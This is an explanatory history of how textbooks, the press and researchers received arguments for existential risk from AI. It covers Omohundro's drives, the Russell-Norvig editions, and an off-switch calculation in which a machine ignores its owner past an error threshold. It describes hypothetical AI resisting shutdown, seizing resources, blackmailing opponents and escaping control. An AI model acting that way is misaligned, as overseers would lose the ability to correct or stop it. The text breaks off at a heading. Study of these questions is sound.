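# How textbooks, the press, AI researchers and the public received the case for existential risk from AI

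## What are the arguments, and what counts as being taken seriously?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct or cause a permanent, severe loss of its prospects. A future in which people survive but machines permanently run the world would also count. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which far surpasses human ability in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people actually have. AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including existential risk.

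The worry is older than computers. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of such ideas, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". For more than a century, it was a concern of novelists and a few mathematicians. Between 1995 and 2026 it spread to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, to bestsellers such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and to front pages. Why it spread and how researchers and the public responded are separate questions from whether the arguments are right, but they are hard to understand without knowing the arguments.

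### The argument in four steps

Versions differ in detail. Most of them share these claims:

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability.
2. The objectives that people give those machines may differ from what people want.
3. A capable system pursuing a wrong objective would resist correction.
4. The loss could be permanent.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first step its best-known form, in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not need an explosion, because slow progress past human ability would also satisfy step one, though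 it would give people more time to notice mistakes at step two.

The classic illustration of step two is a wish that comes true too literally. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote *Cybernetics*, used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, a man with a magic talisman wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere, engineers had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

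*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, retells Bostrom's argument that wording the wish more carefully may not be enough. A superintelligent system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount raises the probability of success a little, which, taken far enough, gives the system a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment. According to what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would not fix the problem by itself, because any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, if intelligence means something like skill at prediction and planning. A machine could understand what people had meant and have no reason to act on it.

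Newcomers tend to find step three strange because it seems to require a machine with a survival instinct. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that no such instinct is necessary. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. As Omohundro (2016) put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a robot without power plays no chess. The goal of playing chess therefore gives the robot a reason to prevent anyone from cutting the power. It also has reason to acquire resources, which would help it play better, to copy itself, because the copies would play more games, and to resist changes to its goal, which would mean less chess. Bostrom gave the name instrumental convergence to the general claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The robot in Omohundro's example acts without malice, and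 takes what it needs because its goal gives no weight to the harm to other people.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used economics to explain why a machine would pursue a goal so doggedly. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of p(o|a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that action and U(o) is the value the agent places on o. A theorem from microeconomics holds that an agent must act as if it were maximising a sum of this kind, or else leave itself open to exploitation. Omohundro's illustration was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. A system able to rewrite its own code would have a reason to remove such flaws, and so would tend to become more like the rational agent that economists describe. If U counts only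 games of chess, almost any action that avoids shutdown has a higher expected utility than one that permits it.

Designers might try to make the system value being shut down, but Burden reports work by Nate Soares and colleagues showing that this creates problems of its own. If the value of shutdown is too low, the system resists the off switch. If it is too high, the system has an incentive to behave so badly that its overseers press the button. If shutdown is valued exactly as much as continued operation, the system gains by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown whenever the results are less than excellent.

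This argument depends heavily on the picture of AI as a maximiser. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence cannot require maximising. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would have to be a maximiser.

The fourth step, permanence, follows from the third. Survivors of a war or an epidemic can rebuild, but here the AI that caused the disaster would still exist, would be more capable than the people trying to undo it, and would have a reason to stop them. Wiener made a milder argument that requires only that the machine be fast, even if it doesn't resist. He wrote that human criticism of such a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

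People can reject the argument at any step. Omohundro, who argued for step three as strongly as anyone, wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that it was extremely hard to build goals in line with human values. He had seen evidence only that simple proposals tended to recreate the problem in more complicated forms.

### The arguments before 2009

All four steps were in print, at least in outline, by 1970. Hardly anyone in AI research worked on them.

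Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, presented the first of these arguments to listeners of *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he said that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but thought the species would still feel greatly humbled. That second remark describes a danger mainly to human pride, from machines that people can still switch off.

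Wiener had a far more prominent platform. He gave his paper as a lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. He complained that many people "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they believed nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it. He countered with game-playing machines such as IBM's checkers program, which, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat its programmer.

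That man was Arthur Samuel, and he was not persuaded. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote in *Science* that September, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel found this reassuring, but Omohundro's argument, half a century later, is entirely about subsidiary intentions. The chess robot guards its power supply because somebody told it to play chess. Samuel's view did not soften with time. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's, which he considered more level-headed, and referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

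The business press sided with Samuel. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) sorted public fears about computers into three: mass unemployment, a humiliating inferiority, and people handing over moral and social decisions to machines. The article mentions the destruction of humanity in its opening lines, alongside Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, but does not return to it. Samuel told the magazine that the chance of building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about the same as that of every American having a coronary on the same night. Other researchers in the article were much more optimistic about what computers could do. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a program that could do practically everything a brain does, and Marvin Minsky of MIT thought computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Burck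 records no alarm from any of them. They accepted something close to step one of the argument but, at least in *Fortune*, did not discuss the later steps.

Good is harder to classify because he advocated building the machine he warned about. In 1959 he had already written that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Yet his famous paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". An article on Gizmodo noted that people who quote him usually leave this sentence out. They often also omit his condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

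In 1970 Good suggested how a machine could get around the off switch that Turing had relied on. It could recommend its own operators, see that they got good pay, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He asked for an association to consider the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but they had not. The Muehlhauser timeline has four entries between Good's appeal and 1993, including a novel and another piece by Good. It understates how much people talked, because it lists only new ideas and Muehlhauser describes it as incomplete. The 1993 entry is an essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes its makers and mentioned human extinction as a possible result. Even Martin Rees, an astronomer who wrote *Our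 Final Century* about threats to civilisation, put Vinge at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden, who quotes the phrase, thinks the scepticism was reasonable because nobody had yet offered a formal framework or any observations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky then founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe superintelligence. The institute turned to the dangers later, and Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. These writers used decision theory and probability, and the arguments became much more exact. But few of them were mainstream AI researchers, and they published from an independent institute,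 from philosophy, and from online communities.

Omohundro (2008) brought the argument closer to AI researchers with his paper on the chess robot and its drives. He had ten minutes to present it in March 2008, at a workshop after a conference on AGI at the University of Memphis. He later recalled expecting listeners to say "Oh my goodness, yes, that's an issue" and start designing safe systems. He also recalled that people at some of his lectures stood up red in the face and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. He was not a neutral witness, although he says that videos of the lectures show these reactions.

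### Legitimacy, agreement, attention and salience

Good's 1970 request helps show what being taken seriously involves. He allowed that the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon might be small, but he wanted people to work on the question. Legitimacy, in this sense, means acceptance of a subject as a proper one for researchers, funders and governments to work on, whether or not they agree with its conclusions.

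People can take an argument seriously without agreeing with it, and the reverse also happens. A funder who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a hundred may still pay for research on it, and an editor may publish a paper that she thinks is wrong. Someone else may tell a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity and also think it a silly thing for a university to study. Attention differs from both, since it is only how much people write, broadcast or read about a subject. *Fortune* ran a long feature in 1964 on computers that might outwit humans, but no research field came of it. Salience is how readily people name an issue unprompted. Many people will say yes when asked whether AI could cause human extinction but never mention it when a pollster asks what worries them.

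Legitimacy is not directly visible, but it leaves traces:

- the space that textbooks give to the subject
- the journals and conferences that accept papers on it
- the money that funders put into it, and the academic posts that exist for it
- what senior researchers will say about it in public, under their own names
- the bodies that governments set up to deal with it

Each of these traces can mislead. One rich donor can sustain a field that nobody else respects, and a textbook author can add a page because students keep asking. A trace is stronger evidence when the person who left it had no prior stake in the argument and gave something up to do so. Dates also matter, because headlines can't have produced the money and the posts if they came later.

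### What each kind of evidence can show

Content analysis means counting themes or tone in a defined body of texts by fixed coding rules, for instance the share of news articles on AI that mention extinction. It can measure quite precisely what was printed, though the result depends on which texts the researchers collected and how they wrote the rules. It doesn't show who read the articles or what they thought of them. Content analysts often count frames. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress in a text or a question. Burck's feature, for example, frames the computer in three ways, as a threat to jobs, to pride and to moral responsibility.

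Polls measure agreement with a particular sentence on a particular day. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle the question "Can machines think?" by a Gallup poll, and a poll cannot settle whether AI will kill everyone either. A poll is the right way to find out what people believe, but it has limits. The wording of a question can influence the answers, and respondents will answer questions they have never considered before. In surveys of researchers, those who care about the subject may also be more likely to reply. If two polls a year apart show rising concern, they do not show why; a book, a film, a new product or a change in the question could be responsible.

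To isolate the effect of exposure to the argument, researchers randomly assign people to read either the argument or something else, or nothing, and then ask both groups the same questions. Because chance decides who reads the argument, any difference in the answers beyond sampling error comes from the reading. Such an experiment usually tests one text at one sitting, so it reveals little about the effect of ten years of headlines. Nobody can run one on the history of a research field, so the evidence there consists of dates, documents, and the recollections of people who, like Omohundro, were present and wanted their side to win.

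## What did the standard AI textbook say about the risk, edition by edition?

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is an undergraduate textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, for many years a research director at Google. It first came out in 1995, and most of its thousand or so pages teach search, logic, probability and machine learning. Russell and Norvig revised it in 2003, 2009 and 2020, so the four editions show how the same two people described the risk from AI to the same audience over twenty-five years. The editions record only what Russell and Norvig thought students should read, which may differ from what other researchers thought.

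### 1995 and 2003

Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, that the final section of the first edition was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In that section, he and Norvig pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

He described his thinking at the time more fully in *Defining Intelligence*, an interview for Edge, a website on science and ideas. In 1994, he said, the picture seemed fairly balanced. AI could bring enormous benefits but also mass unemployment. He also saw an obvious problem with building something smarter than yourself, which he illustrated by asking what a gorilla would think of its ancestors' decision to produce humans. But he lacked "a good understanding of why exactly we would fail" to keep control. He had the first step of the four-step argument and suspected how it ended, but had little to connect the two,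 so the section probably had to leave the question open.

The preface to the second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the changes part by part. The last item, after the new planning methods and hidden Markov models, is "a section on the ethical implications of AI". Russell and Norvig added this section five years before the 2008 papers by Yudkowsky and Omohundro that later editions cite.

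The new section is in Part VIII, the last part of the book. According to the same preface, each of the 27 chapters takes about a week of lectures, and the whole book takes two semesters. A one-semester course that took the chapters in order would end around halfway through, long before the ethics.

### The six risks of the third edition

The third edition came out in 2009, or 2010 by Russell's dating. The 2011 post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes its treatment of the subject at length. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for AI designed to have no wish to harm people. Russell and Norvig mentioned the singularity on page 12 and Friendly AI on page 27, where they called guaranteeing friendliness "also a concern" and promised to return to it in chapter 26.

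Section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", has six items:

1. job losses to automation
2. too much leisure time, or too little
3. the loss of people's sense of being unique
4. the use of AI for undesirable ends
5. a loss of accountability
6. the end of the human race

The first five items get a paragraph or two each, and the sixth, the end of humanity, gets three and a half pages. Three of the first five roughly match the fears that Burck had sorted for *Fortune* in 1964, but he only touched on the sixth.

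They began it by asking whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, then examined three ways it might be.

An AI system may have a false picture of the world. The textbook gives the example of a missile defence system that wrongly detects an attack and launches a counterattack, killing billions. A system could make this mistake with hardly any intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

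The system may also have the wrong utility function, which is the formula that scores outcomes for it to maximise. Russell and Norvig imagined a designer who wants to minimise human suffering and builds a system to make the total over time as small as possible. People always find some way to suffer, even in paradise, so the total is smallest if humanity ends at once. The system's calculation is correct, but the designer made the mistake of counting only suffering, which is the problem in Wiener's monkey's paw example.

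The last danger, which they considered the most serious and the only one unique to AI, is that a system that learns may become something its designers never intended. They quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, including his often-omitted condition that the machine be docile. One LessWrong commenter had read the quotation many times without seeing that condition and went looking for the reason. The commenter found that the Singularity Institute, which was campaigning about the risk, had left it out of its web page on the singularity.

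They also explained why no obvious choice of values is safe. If engineers in 1800 had built a very powerful AI and given it the morals of their day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. So the machine's values must be able to change. But a machine that revises its own values might notice that people think it acceptable to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive. Since human brains are primitive compared with the machine's, it could conclude that killing humans is acceptable too. Russell and Norvig did not resolve this dilemma, but they cited Yudkowsky for the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start while expecting their own designs to have flaws.

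Near the end, Russell and Norvig wrote that Omohundro "hypothesizes" that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society. They also cited Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers. The suggestion is surprising from Minsky, who showed no alarm in *Fortune*. Russell and Norvig drew the modest conclusion that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its only job is to play chess.

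This discussion covers the first two steps of the four-step argument well. For the third, that a capable system would resist correction or grab resources, it relies on a hypothesis from Omohundro and a suggestion from Minsky. Russell and Norvig were reporting on a debate among other people, whom Russell later described as "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He became convinced only by 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

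That order of events makes the third edition better evidence of the subject's legitimacy. Russell gave it three and a half pages of the field's main textbook several years before he thought it so important. He had no cause to promote yet, and he and Norvig evidently considered the subject proper to teach.

### What the people in the footnotes thought

The first commenter on the 2011 LessWrong post wrote that Friendly AI (FAI) "just got a huge increase in legitimacy" and could not think of a bigger boost. Another disputed Russell and Norvig's suggestion that the various approaches to AGI all had their roots in Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of induction, and a third called the textbook's paragraph on this "simply wrong".

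The longest argument was about Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig had summarised his challenge as one of "mechanism design", which meant developing AI systems under "a system of checks and balances". Mechanism design is a branch of economics about setting rules for several parties, each with its own interests, so that their choices add up to a good result. Checks and balances also involve several parties, dividing power among them. One commenter, who had asked for a copy of Yudkowsky's paper, was fairly sure that Yudkowsky made no such claim.

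Someone replied that this was an introductory textbook and nobody should weigh every term. The first commenter disagreed, pointing out that students reach the passage in chapter 26 of 27, after a five-page explanation of mechanism design in section 17.6, and that any American learns about checks and balances in high school. The commenter thought the authors had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. If they had disagreed, the commenter was inclined to side with them, because Yudkowsky had been too quick to dismiss solutions with many agents. The commenter's example was that a coalition of humans and machines could absorb a rogue AI, whereas a single dominant machine would have to defeat it. Another participant wondered whether several machines were much different from one machine with more parts.

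The people in the thread never settled their dispute over the term "mechanism design". The complaint seems fair, since the authors plainly knew what the term meant. But nobody disputed the rest of the authors' summary, which is about fallible designers and utility functions that stay friendly while the system changes.

Despite its quibbles, the Singularity Institute welcomed the coverage. In 2013, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it published a shorter version of the same post. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* closes by saying how happy the institute is to see its work "getting such mainstream academic exposure". MIRI was an interested party, and its reaction is good evidence that people there felt short of academic respectability and thought a textbook could supply some. The reaction doesn't show whether any lecturers or funders changed their minds.

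MIRI also reported that Russell had organised a panel on the impacts of AI at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The speakers included Sebastian Thrun, who had written most of the robotics chapter for the second edition, and Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. By then Russell was inviting outsiders to speak alongside his colleagues as well as citing them.

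### The fourth edition moves it to chapter 1

Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the publisher's page for the fourth edition, gives a publication date of 28 April 2020. The changes it lists include new material on "safe AI" and a broader definition of an AI system, under which the agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for.

Russell and Norvig gave the reason in the first chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*. They called the usual approach the "standard model". In it, people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. They explained that this works for chess, where the objective comes with the game, but works badly for a self-driving car. Any journey carries some risk from other drivers, so a car told to reach its destination safely would stay in the garage if it took safety strictly. Somebody has to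 decide how much risk is worth taking and how much the car may annoy other drivers, and these trade-offs are hard to write down in advance.

They called the task of getting the objective right the value alignment problem. In a laboratory, a wrong objective does little harm, because researchers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Outside the laboratory they may not get another try, and a wrong objective does more harm the more intelligent the system is.

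The 2009 edition reported Omohundro's hypothesis that a chess program could be a risk. In the 2020 edition, Russell and Norvig wrote in their own voice that a chess machine able to reason beyond the board might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. They said this behaviour would not be "unintelligent" or "insane", but would follow logically from making victory the machine's only objective. A LessWrong reader who posted long extracts in September 2020 also noticed that the book had moved from surveying other scholars' views to stating the concerns directly.

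Section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", contains the two analogies that Russell has used most since. The gorilla problem concerns control. About seven million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas and humans split into two branches, and today gorillas have essentially no say over their own future. The authors wrote that if success in AI would put people in the gorillas' position, then perhaps people should stop working on AI and give up its benefits. The King Midas problem concerns objectives. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food and family turned to gold too.

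They did not recommend stopping. If superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, they argued, caution about opening it would be wise. But people design AI systems, so a machine that took control would be the result of a design failure, which engineers can study. Their remedy is to give the machine no fixed purpose. It should try to achieve what people want while knowing that it does not know for certain what that is. This is also an answer to the dilemma they had left open in 2009, because the machine's values would depend on evidence about people instead of staying fixed at those of 1800 or drifting towards exterminating humans as primitive.

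Sixty years after Samuel dismissed Wiener's warning in *Science*, the standard textbook quoted it and built its definition of AI around it.

Publicity played a part in this, though it is hard to say how large a part. Russell and Norvig wrote in this edition that concern about superintelligence had become more widespread with recent advances in deep learning, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and public statements by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk. But Russell dates his own change of mind to 2013. If that is right, it came before the publicity, because Bostrom's book did not appear until 2014.

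The amount of space hardly changed. In the edition sold outside the United States, Russell and Norvig gave the risks and benefits together about three pages (49 to 52), compared with three and a half for extinction alone in 2009. A section of nearly twenty pages on ethics towards the end covers much more than extinction. The more important change is that the subject moved from chapter 26 to the first week of the course, and Russell and Norvig now discuss it in their own voice.

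The 2020 edition is weaker evidence of the field's opinion than the 2009 one, because Russell, one of its two authors, was now an advocate. Pearson's biography describes him as director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and he had published a book for the public on the same theme the year before. Norvig also put his name to the edition, which gives it some weight.

### The off switch as a homework problem

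The largest change in the fourth edition may be that it treats parts of the worry mathematically, which makes them easier to examine students on than warnings are. In the neatest example, the book claims to show that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. The machine has three options.

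- It can act without asking. The expected value is the midpoint of the range, +10.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and leave its owner free to press the switch. Assume the owner knows the true value and judges correctly. There is a 60% chance that the value is positive, in which case it averages +30 and the owner lets the action go ahead. There is a 40% chance that it is negative, and then the owner presses the switch and the result is 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18.

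Deferring to the owner has an expected value 8 higher than acting alone, because the owner's veto prevents a 40% chance of an average loss of 20. The machine leaves the off switch alone because the owner has useful information. It doesn't need a reward for being switched off, which avoids the problem Soares and colleagues had in deciding how large that reward should be.

If the machine is sure that the action is worth +10, asking first also brings it +10, so it gains nothing from the switch. It also gains nothing if it is unsure of the exact value but sure that the value is positive, say between +20 and +60. In this simple setting, the machine gains from the switch only if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

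This result depends heavily on the assumption that the owner always decides correctly. Suppose instead that the owner makes the wrong call a fraction e of the time, whatever the action is worth. Each wrong call either forgoes a good action or permits a bad one, so the expected value of deferring falls from 18 to 18 − 26e. Once e passes about 31%, the machine does better by ignoring its owner and acting.

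That margin shrinks as the machine learns. Suppose that after a year of watching its owner, the machine has narrowed the range to between −5 and +15. Acting alone is then worth +5 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 5.625, an advantage of 0.625. If the owner is wrong more than 10% of the time, the machine does better by acting alone. This is awkward for the new approach, because the machine is supposed to learn what people want, and people are fairly often wrong about their own interests.

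In their chapter on philosophy and ethics, Russell and Norvig described two main obstacles to learning people's preferences. People's choices depend on their preferences only through a complicated mind, so it is hard to infer what someone wanted from what they did. People also may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

Other parts of the programme also became course material. Students learn about assistance games, which are mathematical models in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing at first what the person's objective is. They also learn about inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. Lecturers can set and mark problems on both. Students can learn the material as ordinary decision theory without having an opinion on whether AI will end the world, which probably makes it easier to teach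 in a department where colleagues disagree about the risk.

This material remains a small part of the book. In the international edition, the section on unknown preferences takes about four pages and the one on inverse reinforcement learning about three. Chapter 1 of the fourth edition tells students that the standard model is probably inadequate, but most of the next thousand pages teach it. Russell and Norvig called it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all AI research had stayed within that model, which meant that almost all the technical material in their book had too. Russell had used stronger language in an NZ Herald profile while working on a new edition, saying that they "got it all wrong".

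There is no sign yet of a fifth edition. Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the international version of the fourth edition with a new date, and Pearson's catalogue still listed it in May 2026. The textbook's most recent account of the risk is therefore older than ChatGPT.

### How Wikipedia used it

People who never took an AI course could still see the textbook cited as an authority on Wikipedia. Copies of the article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* from July 2018 and May 2023 both call it "the standard undergraduate AI textbook" and say that it "assesses" that superintelligence "might mean the end of the human race".

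The quoted words come from the heading of the sixth item in the 2009 list. Every item there is something that *might* happen, including that people might have too much leisure time. Wikipedia's word "assesses" suggests that Russell and Norvig had weighed the evidence and reached a finding, when they had named a possibility and gone on to discuss it. The Wikipedia sentence also changes the subject from the success of AI to superintelligence. In the next quotation, about the danger that "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself", the word "superintelligence" is in brackets, so an attentive reader can tell that an editor added it.

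The distortion was fairly mild, since the "might" survived and three and a half pages that end in a call for safeguards are more than a passing mention. Oddly, the editors were still using the 2009 heading three years after the fourth edition, which says outright that the standard model is inadequate and that a machine with the wrong objective will do harm. Quoting that would have suited their purpose better. By the autumn of 2026 someone had toned down the editors' sentence, calling the book "a widely used" textbook and replacing "assesses" with "says".

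### Other textbooks

Students who learned from other textbooks may have read nothing about the risk. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, was for years the usual graduate text on neural networks, and none of its twenty chapters is about safety or ethics. Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024) has no such chapter either, but Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) ends with a chapter on ethics, which opens with value alignment.

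Books on technique tend to leave out social consequences of every kind, including unemployment, and Goodfellow himself helped with the deep-learning chapter in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *A Modern Approach*, so the omissions should not be read as a judgement on the risk. They do show that Russell and Norvig chose to cover the risk and that an AI textbook did not have to.

Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is an entire textbook on AI safety, whereas in 1995 the standard AI textbook had only a closing section with a question for a title. Hendrycks opens with an overview of catastrophic risks from AI and goes on to safety engineering, collective action problems and governance. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the subject, so the book's focus is expected. It is still evidence that there was enough material for such a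 textbook and enough demand for courses to justify one.

### How many students read the pages?

Figures for the reach of *A Modern Approach* are easy to find.

| Date | Institutions | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | more than 600 | Russell and Norvig, preface to the second edition |
| 2011 | 1,200 | *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* |
| 2013 | 1,200 | MIRI |
| 2019 or later | more than 1,300, in 118 countries | author's note in the Penguin edition of Russell's book |
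| 2023 | 1,549 | the textbook's website |

The numbers, though impressive, show less than they seem to. As early as 2003 the authors described their list as one of schools that "have used the book". Such a list is cumulative, so a university that adopted the book in 1998 and dropped it in 2005 would still be on it. The figures also combine all the editions, so they include departments that adopted the book in 2000, whose students got the version with the inconclusive last section.

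Lecturers who adopt the book don't necessarily assign all of it. It has 27 chapters, and at a chapter a week, most lecturers have to leave out about half. The chapter on philosophy and ethics is easy to drop because nothing later depends on it. The move to chapter 1 may therefore have mattered more than any change Russell and Norvig made to the wording, because lecturers usually assign the introduction, though students may not read it.

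There is little evidence of whether courses assign the textbook's pages on risk, and nobody seems to have published a count of those that do. Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on a book-recommendation site, reports that the Open Syllabus Project, which collects university syllabuses and counts the books they list, ranks the textbook among the top titles on AI. That supports the claim that the book is standard, but a syllabus that lists a book need not specify which pages to read. Surveys have since found many AI researchers unfamiliar with basic ideas from AI safety, which suggests that they had not all absorbed chapter 1, although many of them finished their studies before 2020.

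In the 2011 LessWrong thread, someone with no plans to build AI asked which parts of the textbook to read. The reply was to read the first two chapters and the last two, and to skim the introductions, summaries and bibliographies of the chapters in between. That selection included every page on the end of the human race and almost none of the computer science.

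## How did the arguments reach bookshops and front pages?

Most people never read an AI textbook, so those who heard about the risk before 2023 probably did so through a magazine, a newspaper or a popular book, often because somebody famous had commented on it. Over the years, the arguments changed less than who was making them. Reporters treated much the same claim differently when it came from a filmmaker, a physicist, a textbook author or the head of an AI company.

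### Bill Joy's week on television

In 2000 Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he co-founded, and programmers knew him for his work on the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 20,000-word cover story for *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. His main worry about all three was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot or an engineered germ could copy itself, and a small group might need only the right knowledge to build one.

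Superintelligent machines were therefore only part of his subject, and he took the route to extinction he described from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robotic industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. This differs from the four-step argument because humans die out by losing an economic competition, not because someone gives a machine the wrong objective.

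Joy was candid about how he came to take the idea seriously. He had dismissed earlier talk of sentient robots as science fiction, but in the autumn of 1998 he heard it in a hotel bar from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor he respected. The philosopher John Searle, at the same table, objected that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, and Joy was most troubled by a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would be suicide. The book revealed only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy still "saw some merit in the reasoning". He began handing friends the book, letting them read the passage and watching their faces when they found out who wrote it.

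Joy's reputation helped draw attention to his essay. According to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short magazine item, he appeared on seven networks and programmes between 13 and 17 March, including CNN, Fox News and *Good Morning America*. Markoff (2000), reporting for the *New York Times*, explained that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, whereas Joy was a leading computer researcher. In *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, cisler (2000), a subscriber to an internet mailing list, wrote that the essay was worth a look "because of the credentials of the writer", but that others had already said the same things.

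Joy's credentials carried much less weight among his peers. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. Three weeks later Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, found Silicon Valley unimpressed. Joy wanted researchers to give up certain kinds of knowledge. The nanotechnology expert Ralph Merkle called this foolish if other countries might go ahead, and Moravec told Chaudhry that turning into robots was "both inevitable and desirable". Brown and Duguid (2000), one of them the chief scientist of Xerox, agreed that people should listen to Joy but thought he had overlooked how society controls technology. Joy said that ordinary people seemed "more able to get the point".

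He got a great deal of attention for a few weeks, but he had built operating systems and chips, so colleagues could treat his views on robots as those of a talented outsider. In October, Dixon (2000, *Manifest Technology*) profiled him for a New Jersey newspaper under the headline "Our Technological Future: Star Trek or Terminator?" In *The Terminator*, a 1984 film, a military computer turns on humanity and sends a killer robot back in time. Writers on the subject mentioned the film very often over the next twenty years.

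### A filmmaker's book

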